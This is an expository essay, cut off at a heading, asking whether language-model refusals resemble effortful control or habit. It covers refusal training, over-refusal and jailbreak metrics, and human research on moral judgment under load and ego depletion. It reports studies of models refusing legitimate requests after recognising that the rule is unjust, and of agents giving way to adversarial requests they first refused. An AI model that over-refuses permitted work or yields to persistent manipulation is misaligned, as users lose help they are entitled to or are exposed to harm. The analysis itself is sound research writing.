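# Whether language model refusals behave like effortful control or automatic habit

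## What effortful control, habit and refusal mean

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and the companies that offer such models as assistants train them to turn down harmful requests. Suppose a user asks an assistant for an email that poses as the recipient's bank and asks for a password. The assistant replies that it can't help with that, gives a reason in a sentence, and perhaps offers to explain how people can spot such emails. This is an ordinary refusal: the model declines to do what a request asks because it judges the request harmful. "Judges" is shorthand, since how the network gets from the request to the reply is the open question. (Models also decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) traces both sorts to a shared commitment to decline, which then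 takes a different form depending on the grounds.)

Psychology offers two possible explanations for such a reply. Under effortful control, the model's default is to help by writing the email, and a further process that draws on limited resources overrides that default. Under habit, something in the request, such as a bank's name close to the word "password", triggers a reply that training has tied to similar cues, without any weighing of whether to help. An effortful refusal should give way when the model has to handle other tasks, answer quickly or resist repeated requests. A habitual refusal should hold up under those conditions, but it should fail to occur when a harmful request uses wording that training never covered, or occur when an innocent request looks harmful. Psychologists have long debated the same two explanations in people, for instance in arguments over Joshua Greene's dual-process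 theory of moral judgment.

### How developers train refusals and researchers score them

Training begins with a base model, a network that has learnt only to continue text. Given the request for the bank email, it will often produce a plausible continuation, which may well be the email. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a good refusal. Fine-tuning adjusts the network to make each word of the example reply a little more probable given what came before. It minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th word of the reply. This expression has no term for harm, so the adjustment rewards correct prediction of the refusal, whatever features of the request the prediction was based on.

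The example replies usually have two parts, a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't…") and a reason. To reduce false refusals, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the two by having a language model rewrite the training replies. The rewrite either moves the statement to another position or deletes it along with every apology, leaving only the reason. This matters for the habit account because a stock apology is a fixed response that a model could learn to associate with alarming words, while a reason has to fit the request.

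Reinforcement learning comes next. In the preference version, people or another model compare two replies to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give each reply a score r, such that the chance of someone preferring reply a to reply b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring replies. In the rule version, a model grades each reply against written rules, and the grade serves as the reward. Both versions repeat the sequence of prompt, reply and reward many thousands of times.

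Refusal training resembles the procedure that produces habits in laboratory animals, but this is only weak evidence that refusals are habits. A network that had learnt to work out whom a request could hurt would earn the same reward as one that had learnt a list of bad phrases, as long as both responded the same way to every training prompt.

Scoring a model's refusals takes at least three numbers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites OpenAI's example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers mostly report it for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply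 with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Pattison and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models by Cui and colleagues (2025), which found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and its over-refusal rate. This correlation doesn't show whether refusal is habitual or controlled. Habit could produce it if the same cues set off both kinds of refusal, but so could careful judgment, because a stricter judge has a lower threshold for "harmful" and refuses more requests of both kinds.

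*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which tests models inside software for scientific work, reports both refusal and attack success rates and warns that neither can be found by subtracting the other from 100%. Some replies neither refuse nor help. The study also averages refusals over three runs, but its attack figure covers three attempts together. If a model refuses 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, and otherwise gives a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in three attempts is 1 − 0.9³. Its attack success rate would then be about 27% if one harmful answer counts as a success.

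Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. One simple method is to search the reply for set phrases. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) uses an English-only list, expanded to catch wording such as "I am not allowed to", which is frequent in the Qwen models. Pattison and colleagues instead use a second model to classify each reply as help, hard refusal or deflection, which catches polite non-answers that a phrase list would miss.

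A refusal may not last, so the rate of first refusals alone doesn't show how often a model holds to them. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, measures how often a model that has refused a request later carries it out. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76% of adversarial runs and later gave way in 8% of those. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% and later gave way in more than a quarter of those.

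### What makes a process automatic

Psychologists have mostly treated automaticity as several properties. The subtitle of John Bargh's chapter *The four horsemen of automaticity* (1994) lists four: awareness, efficiency, intentions and control. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, a review that builds on earlier work with Jan De Houwer, defines each precisely enough to test.

A person controls a process when they have a goal about it and that goal causes the intended outcome. The goal may be to start the process, which makes it intentional, or to stop or change it. A process is efficient if it needs little attention, so that it still runs when attention is scarce. It is fast if it needs little time. It is unconscious if the person is unaware of its input, its output or the step from one to the other. Most of these features are matters of degree.

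Moors treats the features as conditions under which a process can run, and argues that they can compensate for one another, so extra attention or a stronger stimulus can make up for a shortage of time. A model that still refuses a request for a bomb while doing a second task may therefore do so because the request is so blatant. A test that uses only blatant requests can't show whether the same model would catch a less obvious harm under the same load.

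In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) restate their case that psychologists should stop dividing mental processes into System 1, which is fast, effortless and unintended, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and deliberate. They argue that nobody has shown that these features correlate, that there are good reasons to expect that they don't, and that the features themselves are incoherent. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* retells some of their counterexamples. A skilled typist doesn't monitor each keystroke but never starts typing without meaning to. In another example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks that the ball costs ten cents, though it costs five. This response is uncontrollable, because no known manipulation gets people to think of a different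 wrong answer first, but it is also intentional, because it comes only to someone who is trying to solve the puzzle.

Gordon Pennycook and four co-authors replied that dual-process theory never needed the bundles and can rest on a single defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature which correlates with nothing else predicts nothing. They have a point, and it limits what we can conclude about refusals. If a model still refuses while doing a second task, the refusal is efficient in that setting, but it may still be intended, and the model may still have been able to do otherwise. Moors advises specifying which feature one means when calling a process automatic. For refusals, the testable features are efficiency, speed and control, while awareness is hard to even define for a network.

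Writers on AI apply the labels "System 1" and "System 2" differently. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with its reasoning switched off as a stand-in for System 1 and the same model with high reasoning for System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls language models in general System 2 machines, because they produce their output step by step, and reserves "System 1" for small, fast classifiers.

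Halimeh and colleagues tested 3,600 simulated shoppers, built on six models, in an online grocery store. More reasoning made the agents less likely to accept a preselected default but more likely to follow a cue about what other people do. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily mean more control, and may just make a model more susceptible to a different kind of pressure.

### Habit and the devaluation test

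Habit has a sharper definition than automaticity because it comes with a test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then devalue the pellets away from the lever, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with nausea. When the rats return to the lever, pressing it delivers no pellets (testing in extinction), so they can't learn from pressing that it brings food they no longer want. Rats with moderate training press less than they would for food they still want, but rats with very long training keep pressing. This persistence defines the behaviour as a habit, meaning a response that the surroundings trigger regardless of the outcome's present value.

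A second test, contingency degradation, changes what the action does but leaves the reward's value alone. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) explains that the experimenter reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. A habit should persist despite this change too.

Repetition alone is a poor guide to whether a habit has formed. In one of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist. Some had two practice trials per signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. If long practice made habits, the heavily trained group should have kept pressing for the safe wrist more often than the other group. It didn't, and four further experiments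 with other tasks and rewards also failed to show that more training produced habits. Even with animals the effect is unreliable. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to their outcome after extensive training. So a large number of refusals in a model's training data is weak evidence that refusing has become a habit.

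The test can also mislead in the other direction, by making behaviour look habitual when it isn't. Some researchers rewarded participants with snacks, devalued the snacks by letting them eat until they were full, and concluded that most had formed a habit after a single day's practice. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of those participants still wanted the snacks. They used money instead of food and made the devalued outcome a loss. Most of the 107 students in their main analysis adjusted their behaviour. Habit-like pressing was more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions, and it varied with how well the devaluation had worked for each person. Before calling a behaviour a habit, researchers therefore need to check that the subject understood the instructions and that the devaluation worked.

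### The same test on a model

The purpose of refusing the bank email is to prevent a fraud. The counterpart of devaluation is to remove that purpose while keeping the request as close to the original as possible. One can change the facts, so that the email goes to staff who have agreed to a security drill, or change the rule, so that whoever deploys the model expressly permits such drills. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depend on their purpose, but if it continues, they look habitual. A counterpart to contingency degradation is a case in which refusing causes the harm, such as when a carer needs to know which dose of a medicine is dangerous in order to avoid it.

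The analogy fits unusually well in one respect: once developers have fixed a model's weights, no reward follows its refusals, so every test of the model is a test in extinction. It is weaker in another, because an experimenter knows that the rat was working for pellets, but nobody knows what, if anything, a model's refusals are for. If training had tied refusals to graders' approval rather than to preventing harm, removing the harm would leave the "outcome" unchanged, and continued refusal would not show whether the behavior was a habit.

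*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) gives a clean example of a changed-rule design, though it studies refusals to answer questions about images that don't contain the answer. The image and question stay the same while the policy varies: no policy, refuse when the evidence is missing, refuse only harmful requests, or refuse whatever one should not answer. Each instruction comes before the question in some runs and after it in others, which helps separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of its position. Every question is harmless, so a safety refusal under the harm-only policy shows the model applying the rule to cases it doesn't cover.

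The study by Pattison and colleagues is the closest match to a devaluation test for harmful requests. They used a model to help write 1,290 requests for ways to get round a rule. In a control group, the rule is fair. In the rest, the rule doesn't warrant obedience because the authority is illegitimate, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone applies it unfairly, or the user has a good reason for an exception. For example, the rule might be a housing policy that discriminates against families. The team excluded cases where the injustice was debatable, and cases where the user's plan involved forgery or anything else that would give a model a separate reason to refuse.

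Across 18 model configurations, 16 of them with reasoning switched on, the models refused 75.4% of the requests involving a defeated rule. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the fact that defeated the rule and still refused. Those refusals can't be explained by the models overlooking the changed facts, a possibility the human studies also checked for. Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal has become disconnected from the models' ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

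This is decent evidence for something habit-like, with two reservations. First, measuring insensitivity requires comparing the refusal rates for defeated rules and fair ones, so a high rate for defeated rules isn't enough. Second, a model might be applying a considered policy of never helping anyone evade a rule, which could be a bad policy without being a habit.

Other results suggest the opposite. In one setting of *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), only the sentence giving the user's motive changes. Refusals by Claude and Kimi varied with how much the stated purpose mattered for safety research, where refusals included replies that left out the harmful core of the task and explained why. They wouldn't have varied this way if they didn't depend on reasons. The results may differ because models treat a research purpose differently from an unjust rule, or because different models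 were tested. There may be no single answer that covers all refusals.

### A third account, and what each one predicts

The finding that models can recognise why a rule fails and still enforce it suggests that a refusal has more than one part. Moors points out that any process breaks down into smaller ones, which need not have the same features. On a third account, recognising harm is automatic but deciding how to respond is not. The network detects that the bank email is a fraud quickly and with little processing, whatever else is going on. Whether it then refuses, complies, asks a question or offers a safer version depends on a further step that uses context, instructions and rules. Pressure can disrupt this step. Pattison and colleagues mention one piece of support, a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that networks encode a request's harmfulness separately from refusal.

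The three accounts part company under five kinds of change.

| Change | Effortful control | Habit | Automatic recognition, controlled decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second task | Refusals fall, and fall further as the task gets harder | Refusals of familiar requests hold | The model still registers the harm; its response gets cruder, above all in borderline cases |
| Less time to think | Refusals fall when the model reasons briefly or not at all | Refusals hold, and over-refusals may rise because nothing corrects the first response | Clear cases stay the same; unclear ones revert to whatever the default is |
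| Repeated demands | Refusals weaken with each demand, even if the demands are unrelated | Refusals hold for as long as the cue is present | Recognition holds; the decision may yield to accumulated argument |
| Changed wording, same meaning | Little change if the model understands the request | Refusals drop for unfamiliar wording; harmless lookalikes set them off | Depends on whether recognition extends to the new wording |
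| Changed rule or facts | Refusals follow the change | Refusals continue as before | Refusals follow the change, though the model still registers anything that looks harmful |

The effortful-control column is based on the assumption that compliance is the default and refusal overrides it. Heavy safety training could reverse this, making refusal the first response to anything alarming, so that the model needs extra work to see that the shop owner's question is innocent. A second task would then produce more refusals. Load tests therefore need harmless lookalikes as well as harmful requests. On harmful requests alone, a refusal rate that holds steady under load could come from a habit or from an effortful process that the load was too light to disturb.

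A falling refusal rate is ambiguous too. A model doing two tasks at once may lose track of what the user asked for and fail to detect a harm it would otherwise refuse. To attribute the drop to a loss of control, an experimenter has to show that the model still interpreted the request correctly, for example by having it describe the request or rate how harmful it is under the same load. The row on repeated demands is based on ego depletion, the disputed idea that self-control runs down with use. It needs a similar check, because a long conversation adds arguments and context as well as demands. Any claim about what counts as load in a transformer, the type of network behind these models, needs its own justification, since a task that tires or distracts a person may not affect a network that way.

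The last row is the most important for distinguishing habit from the other two accounts, but it does not measure effort. Whether or not a refusal follows changes in the rules, it could fail or hold up under load.

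## Human experiments on moral judgment under mental load

Psychologists have tested human judgments about harm under mental load for almost twenty years, mostly to check a single theory. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, and his collaborators hold that an automatic emotional response drives people to condemn killing one person to save several, while a controlled process that weighs harms against benefits drives people to approve of it. Psychologists call the condemning answer "deontological", after moral theories based on duties and rights, and the approving answer "utilitarian", after the theory that the best act is the one with the best consequences. Greene writes of "characteristically" deontological or utilitarian judgments because the labels describe how someone would most naturally defend an answer, and a person can give a utilitarian answer without having heard of utilitarianism.

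Greene wanted to explain why people judge two similar cases differently. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people disapprove, though the number of deaths is the same. On Greene's account, the thought of pushing someone sets off a strong automatic response, which controlled reasoning rarely overrides. The thought of pulling a lever sets off a weak response or none, so people usually decide by cost-benefit reasoning.

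In Greene's theory, people hold back from harm easily, and approving of it takes effort. This is the reverse of the everyday picture of self-control, in which people strain to hold back from doing harm.

The early evidence came from brain scans and response times. In 2001 Greene and colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of footbridge-like harms than to reject them, as expected if they first had to overcome an emotional response. McGuire and colleagues later reanalyzed the data dilemma by dilemma and found that the effect disappeared without a few dilemmas that almost everybody answered the same way. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a critical review of the theory, Greene mostly accepted this point and referred to a newer experiment that had manipulated mental load instead of only timing people.

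### Slower but not rarer

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave 82 participants "high-conflict" dilemmas, meaning footbridge-like cases on which people disagree. In one, enemy soldiers will find a group of hiding people unless a parent smothers their own crying baby. About 60% of people choose to smother the baby, according to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*. The text of each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time. In the load condition, participants also watched digits stream beneath the text and pressed a key whenever they saw a 5. In the other condition, they only answered the dilemma.

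Greene and colleagues predicted that mental load would make utilitarian judgments slower, rarer or both. Load slowed them by an average of 0.75 seconds, according to *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), and did not slow deontological judgments. But participants approved of the harmful act just as often under load as without it.

In the theory, an automatic "no" comes first, and scarce control has to override it before a person can reach a utilitarian judgment. Taking some control away should therefore make approvals rarer, but the second task only made them slower. The delay suggests that reaching a utilitarian judgment uses something that spotting digits also uses, so that one has to wait for the other, but it doesn't show that the judgment fails when that resource runs short. Similarly, a second task that made a language model reason for longer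 but left its refusal rate unchanged would not have weakened its refusals.

Greene and colleagues suggested that participants had been determined to "push through" the load. Scientific American points out that this explanation works only if people knew in advance that they wanted to reach a utilitarian answer. The article also notes that utilitarian judgments often depend on numbers, and the second task consisted of numbers. People may have rechecked how many lives were at stake because the digits had confused them. A search for letters or colours would have avoided this problem.

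Slow approvals may not require an override. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012) explains them by a symmetric conflict between two tendencies. Each dilemma has a difficulty b, which is how hard it is to give the utilitarian answer, and each person has a leaning θ towards such answers. The chance of a utilitarian answer is σ(θ − b), with σ as in the formula for reward models. People take longest when θ and b are close, whichever answer they give. Most people's leaning is well below the footbridge dilemma's difficulty, so those who approve of pushing tend to have a θ close to b and to answer slowly. This would account for slow approvals in general, but it doesn't by itself explain why the digit task slowed only approvals, so the 2008 result is still some evidence that the two tasks share a resource.

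### Larger samples and first answers

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much bigger test, with about 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged whether the harmful act was right in four dilemmas, including the switch and the footbridge. In the load experiment, 143 Swedish students answered under load and 168 served as controls. All the students under load first watched a silent video while keeping their eyes off words on the screen, and some also held seven-digit numbers in memory while they answered. Students under load gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time, against 50.7% for the controls. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine (p = 0.11).

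In a separate experiment on time pressure, 543 people had to answer within 35 seconds and 559 had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave slightly more utilitarian answers (48.6% against 45.3%), but the difference was again within the range of chance. On the footbridge dilemma, 25% of the hurried group approved of pushing, compared with 15% of those who had to wait. This difference was clear, and it was the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

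Quinlan and Cohen say that small samples can't explain these null results. That is fair for the time-pressure experiment, which had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17. But the load experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 or larger. The drop it found was roughly 0.18, in the direction Greene predicted, so a small effect of load remains possible. The time-pressure experiment also has a weakness, because 35 seconds is long enough to read a short dilemma and think about it. When Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure makes people more intuitive, they used a different puzzle with a seven-second limit.

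To limit deliberation, Bago and De Neys (2019) had participants give a first answer under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots. Participants then answered again with no deadline or memory task. Quinlan and Cohen report that about 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian, and 10% were deontological both times. Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5% followed a first answer that was also utilitarian. If people reached utilitarian answers by overriding an automatic objection, most of those answers should have followed a deontological one.

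Greene's theory can explain part of this result. About 85% of final answers were in favor of the harm, so many of these dilemmas can't have provoked much resistance, and under the theory a weak automatic response leaves little to override. Still, the result rules out the simple view that cost-benefit answers always need time and free attention.

De Neys explains the pattern with a hybrid model, in which a dilemma triggers a deontological and a utilitarian intuition at the same time. The stronger intuition determines the first answer, and deliberation is most likely to change it when the two are close in strength. Białek and De Neys (2017) report in *Dual processes and moral conflict* that even people who gave deontological answers were sensitive to the conflict with the greater good, and that load didn't remove this sensitivity. Load did reduce utilitarian choices in one of their experiments.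 Together, these results look like the third account of refusal, in which recognition is automatic and the decision is controlled.

The interpretation of another experiment depends on which conditions are compared. Trémolière and Bonnefon varied the number of lives saved and had participants remember dot patterns of different difficulty. As Quinlan and Cohen recount, a harder pattern reduced approval of killing one person to save five, but not of killing one to save 500. This suggests that a huge benefit needs no effortful weighing. Critics instead compared responses to the two numbers of lives at each level of load. The number made no difference under light load, but under heavy load people approved more often when it was larger, so on this comparison only people under heavy load responded to consequences.

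Most of these experiments share a design flaw. The utilitarian answer requires action and the deontological answer requires inaction, so load might change people's readiness to act rather than their moral views. Gawronski and colleagues (2017) found that load did affect people's general tendency towards inaction but not their sensitivity to consequences. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, separated these two effects by adding omission dilemmas, in which a friend is about to pull the lever and you can stop him, so the utilitarian answer is to do nothing.

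In Zheng and colleagues' first study, 97 university students in China (after exclusions) remembered either a complex pattern of dots (high load) or a simple row (low load). In the action dilemmas, the high-load group made utilitarian choices 71% of the time and the low-load group 57%, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. In the omission dilemmas the rates were 70% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with attention to spare think about their own responsibility for the death, which makes them less willing to act. If so, refusing to harm takes more effort than making the utilitarian choice. In a second study, where saving the group meant sacrificing a relative, participants again chose the sacrifice more often under load (50% against 34%).

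The samples are small, and the evidence for the main comparison in the first study is not strong (p = 0.035). It is also unclear how much mental load the complex patterns imposed. Participants saw them for three seconds instead of two, and remembered them slightly better than the simple rows (92% against 90%).

### Pooling the experiments

Because the results conflict, the average across studies is more informative than any single one. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. Some studies imposed a second task or a time limit. Others tired participants beforehand, or used instructions and puzzles to make them more or less reflective. Rehren included only judgments about what one should do, which excludes questions like "Would you do it?", the kind Zheng and colleagues asked.

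The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. A positive value means that people with more room to deliberate gave more utilitarian answers, as Greene predicts. The pooled estimate was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 and p = 0.057. The small size of the effect matters more than whether p falls just above or just below 0.05. If half of people approve of a harm, an effect of 0.06 would change that share by two or three percentage points, and an effect at the top of the interval would change it by only about five.

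Published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Results from small studies vary more widely around the true value than results from large ones, and without publication bias they should fall on both sides of it. Rehren found hardly any small published studies with results that went against Greene, which suggests that such results went unpublished. Rehren tried two corrections for this bias.

Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from the sparser side of the scatter, adds mirror images of studies on the other side, and recalculates the average. Here it added 17, and the average fell to −0.02. PET-PEESE instead fits a line through the results, gᵢ = b₀ + b₁·SEᵢ, where SEᵢ is the standard error of result i. The intercept b₀ estimates the effect in a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero. If this first step detects an effect, a second step replaces SEᵢ with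 its square. PET-PEESE gave an estimate of −0.11, a small effect in the direction opposite to the one Greene predicted.

Rehren warns that PET-PEESE tends to over-correct. The method adjusts for any link between imprecision and effect size as if it were bias, but small studies can have larger effects for other reasons. For example, an experimenter with 60 students in a laboratory can impose a harder second task than one with 800 people filling in an online survey. The intercept is also the predicted effect for a study with no sampling error, and every real sample has some. Rehren seems right to read the −0.11 as better evidence of no effect than of a reversed one.

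Rehren then checked whether the effect appears under particular conditions:

| Studies included | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| All, after trim-and-fill | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| All, after PET-PEESE | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
| Only footbridge-like ("personal") dilemmas | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Only high-conflict personal dilemmas | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
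| Several manipulations combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| Successful check on the manipulation | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Student samples | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| European samples | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Peer-reviewed studies | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Studies without peer review | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |

The rows on personal dilemmas provide the strongest evidence against the theory, because Greene had recommended testing it on exactly these cases and the effect there is no larger than elsewhere. Combining manipulations should make them more powerful, but the results of studies that did so tend in the opposite direction. Rehren knows of no version of the theory that predicts a larger effect in students or in Europeans.

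The best support for Greene's view comes from the studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked, which show a small positive effect of 0.11. But this effect didn't differ reliably from the effect in the other studies, and among this many subgroups one or two will look significant by chance. The subgroup figures also aren't corrected for publication bias. The studies without peer review give an idea of what the journals left out. One is Houston's (2010) master's thesis from Greene's university, *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere*, which reports four online experiments with nearly 700 participants.

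Rehren concedes that many of the 68 studies were weak. Nearly half reported no check that the manipulation had worked, and very few had registered their plans in advance. But dismissing them for that reason would also mean dismissing much of the evidence for the theory. Rehren's analysis does not challenge the slowing that Greene and colleagues found in 2008, because it pooled people's answers, not their response times.

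### From the answer to the process

These studies mostly attribute approving answers to cost-benefit reasoning and disapproving ones to an emotional prohibition. Quinlan and Cohen argue that a choice reveals the process behind it only if people use no other process, each of the two always favours the same answer, and neither ever makes a mistake.

Without the last assumption, the approval rate no longer shows how many people reasoned by costs and benefits. Let p be the share who did, and e the rate at which either process produces the wrong answer. The share who approve is then p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. If 60% approve, it could be that 60% weighed costs and benefits and nobody made an error, or that everybody weighed them and 40% made an error. Load may also make people answer more randomly, which pushes any rate towards 50%. That alone could explain the rise from 15% to 25% on the footbridge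 dilemma under time pressure.

Conway and Gawronski (2013) had already tried to measure the two kinds of reasoning separately, with a method called process dissociation. It adds dilemmas in which acting would cause more harm than it prevents, so that the act is wrong by both. Let U be the probability that cost-benefit reasoning determines the answer, and D the probability that the prohibition determines it when cost-benefit reasoning does not. People then reject the harmful act with probability U + (1 − U)D in the added dilemmas and (1 − U)D in the standard ones, so U is the first probability minus the second. If people reject 80% of the acts in the added dilemmas and 50% in the standard ones, U is 0.3 and D is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

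Conway and Gawronski found that mental load lowered U, their estimate of cost-benefit reasoning, as Greene would expect. Across the 12 studies of this kind that Rehren could pool, the pooled effect was 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23. Quinlan and Cohen object that the equations used to calculate U still assume what needs testing, because they treat every departure from the utilitarian answer as a failure to use cost-benefit reasoning, even though some could be mistakes in using it.

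Dual-process theorists can reasonably reply that their prediction needs much weaker assumptions. Suppose the controlled process determines the answer with probability q, and the automatic process determines it otherwise. People approve with probability a under the controlled process and b under the automatic one, so overall approval is qa + (1 − q)b. If controlled reasoning favours approval more often (a > b), and load lowers q while leaving a and b roughly unchanged, approval should fall. Neither process has to be free of error or always favour the same answer. This preserves the logic of the load experiments, but it also makes Rehren's result harder to dismiss, because the pooled data do not show fewer approvals under load.

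Greene has since accepted De Neys's case that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, and says in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the theory needs revision. He still maintains that there are two systems, and names studies of people with brain damage as the best evidence. In one study that Quinlan and Cohen discuss, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in bringing emotion into decisions, approved of more footbridge-like harms than healthy people did. This is reasonable evidence that the prohibition on such harms has an emotional source, but it doesn't show that approving of them takes effort, which is what load experiments test.

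### What Greene's theory would predict for refusals

If the theory is right anyway, mental load shouldn't weaken a prohibition on harm, because the process behind deontological decisions, as Patil et al. (2021) describe it, is automatic and doesn't depend on limited resources. If refusals work the same way, a model asked to write the fraudulent bank email should refuse just as often while it does a second task. But it should make fewer exceptions, such as writing the email for an agreed security drill or telling a carer which dose of a medicine is dangerous, because these require the model to weigh a benefit against something that looks alarming. Over-refusals would then rise, as they would if safety training had made refusal the default.

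A good test of this prediction needs requests in which helping does some harm but refusing does more. Blatantly harmful requests can't distinguish Greene's two processes well. A plain fraud, for example, has no benefit to weigh against the harm, so both processes would lead to condemning it, and a steady refusal rate would fit either one.

Refusing is also a way of doing less, so a load that only made a model less inclined to act would preserve refusals too. The omission dilemmas suggest avoiding this problem by testing cases where preventing harm requires action. For example, an agent handling payments might notice that a transfer in progress is part of a fraud, and have the authority to cancel it. If a prohibition on harm survives load, the agent should still cancel the transfer while working on another task.

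## Human experiments on self-control, depletion and habit

People in the dilemma experiments only had to say what was right, without giving anything up. A refusal is closer to holding back from an act despite a pull towards it, as when a dieter turns down cake or a doctor declines to prescribe antibiotics that a patient demands but doesn't need. From 1998, the leading theory held that such restraint draws on a limited resource and weakens with use.

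The social psychologist Roy Baumeister originated the theory of ego depletion. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he traces it to a pattern in older research. Sailors watching sonar screens for enemy submarines couldn't keep their attention up indefinitely, even though their lives depended on it, and people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. Baumeister inferred that all acts of self-control draw on one store of energy, which he called willpower. Ego depletion is the drop in self-control when that store runs low.

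In the best-known early experiment, hungry students sat in a room with fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes, and some of them could eat only the radishes. They then tried to solve geometric puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after 8.35 minutes on average, according to slides from a talk by Baumeister. Students who had eaten chocolate lasted 18.90 minutes, and students who had seen no food lasted 20.86.

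Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, call this design the sequential task paradigm. One group starts with a task that demands self-control and the other with an easier version, and then both do a different task that also demands self-control. Because the two tasks have little else in common, a worse second result from the group that started with the harder version suggests that the tasks share a resource. Unlike in a dual-task experiment, the first task ends before the second begins, so the theory needs a state that carries over from one to the other.

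### A large effect that shrank

In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 published tests of depletion and found an average effect of d = 0.62. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen depleted person does worse than a randomly chosen control with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 67% for Hagger's estimate, compared with 50% if depletion has no effect. Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that he turned to the literature after having trouble getting the effect in his own laboratory.

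Carter and McCullough had also failed to produce the effect, and they suspected that such failures were rarely published. Of the 198 tests, 151 were statistically significant. Even on their most generous estimate, the average test had a 63% chance of detecting the effect, so only about 125 should have been significant. They then applied the two corrections for publication bias that Rehren later used on moral judgments. Trim-and-fill added 73 studies presumed missing and left an effect of about 0.5. The regression method, PET-PEESE, gave −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.02. For the 104 tests of controlling impulses, which are the closest to refusal, PET-PEESE gave −0.24, which was also not reliably different from zero.

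The −0.10 estimate comes from the first step of PET-PEESE, which tends to over-correct and so could hide a modest effect. The second step would have given 0.25. Carter and McCullough defend the method with a case in which the unbiased answer is known. The full set of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator showed an effect of 0.31, while the published trials alone showed 0.41. PET-PEESE gave 0.29 when applied to the published trials. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, from a literature with much milder bias.

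Defenders of the depletion effect replied in *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* that a later meta-analysis by the critics still found an effect of 0.43 in its broadest analysis. But that figure is not corrected for bias, and the two sides disagree about that correction. Baumeister also argues that if the published successes were due to chance, as many studies would have found that depletion improves performance as found that it harms it. That would be true only if journals published results regardless of direction.

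### Many laboratories, one plan

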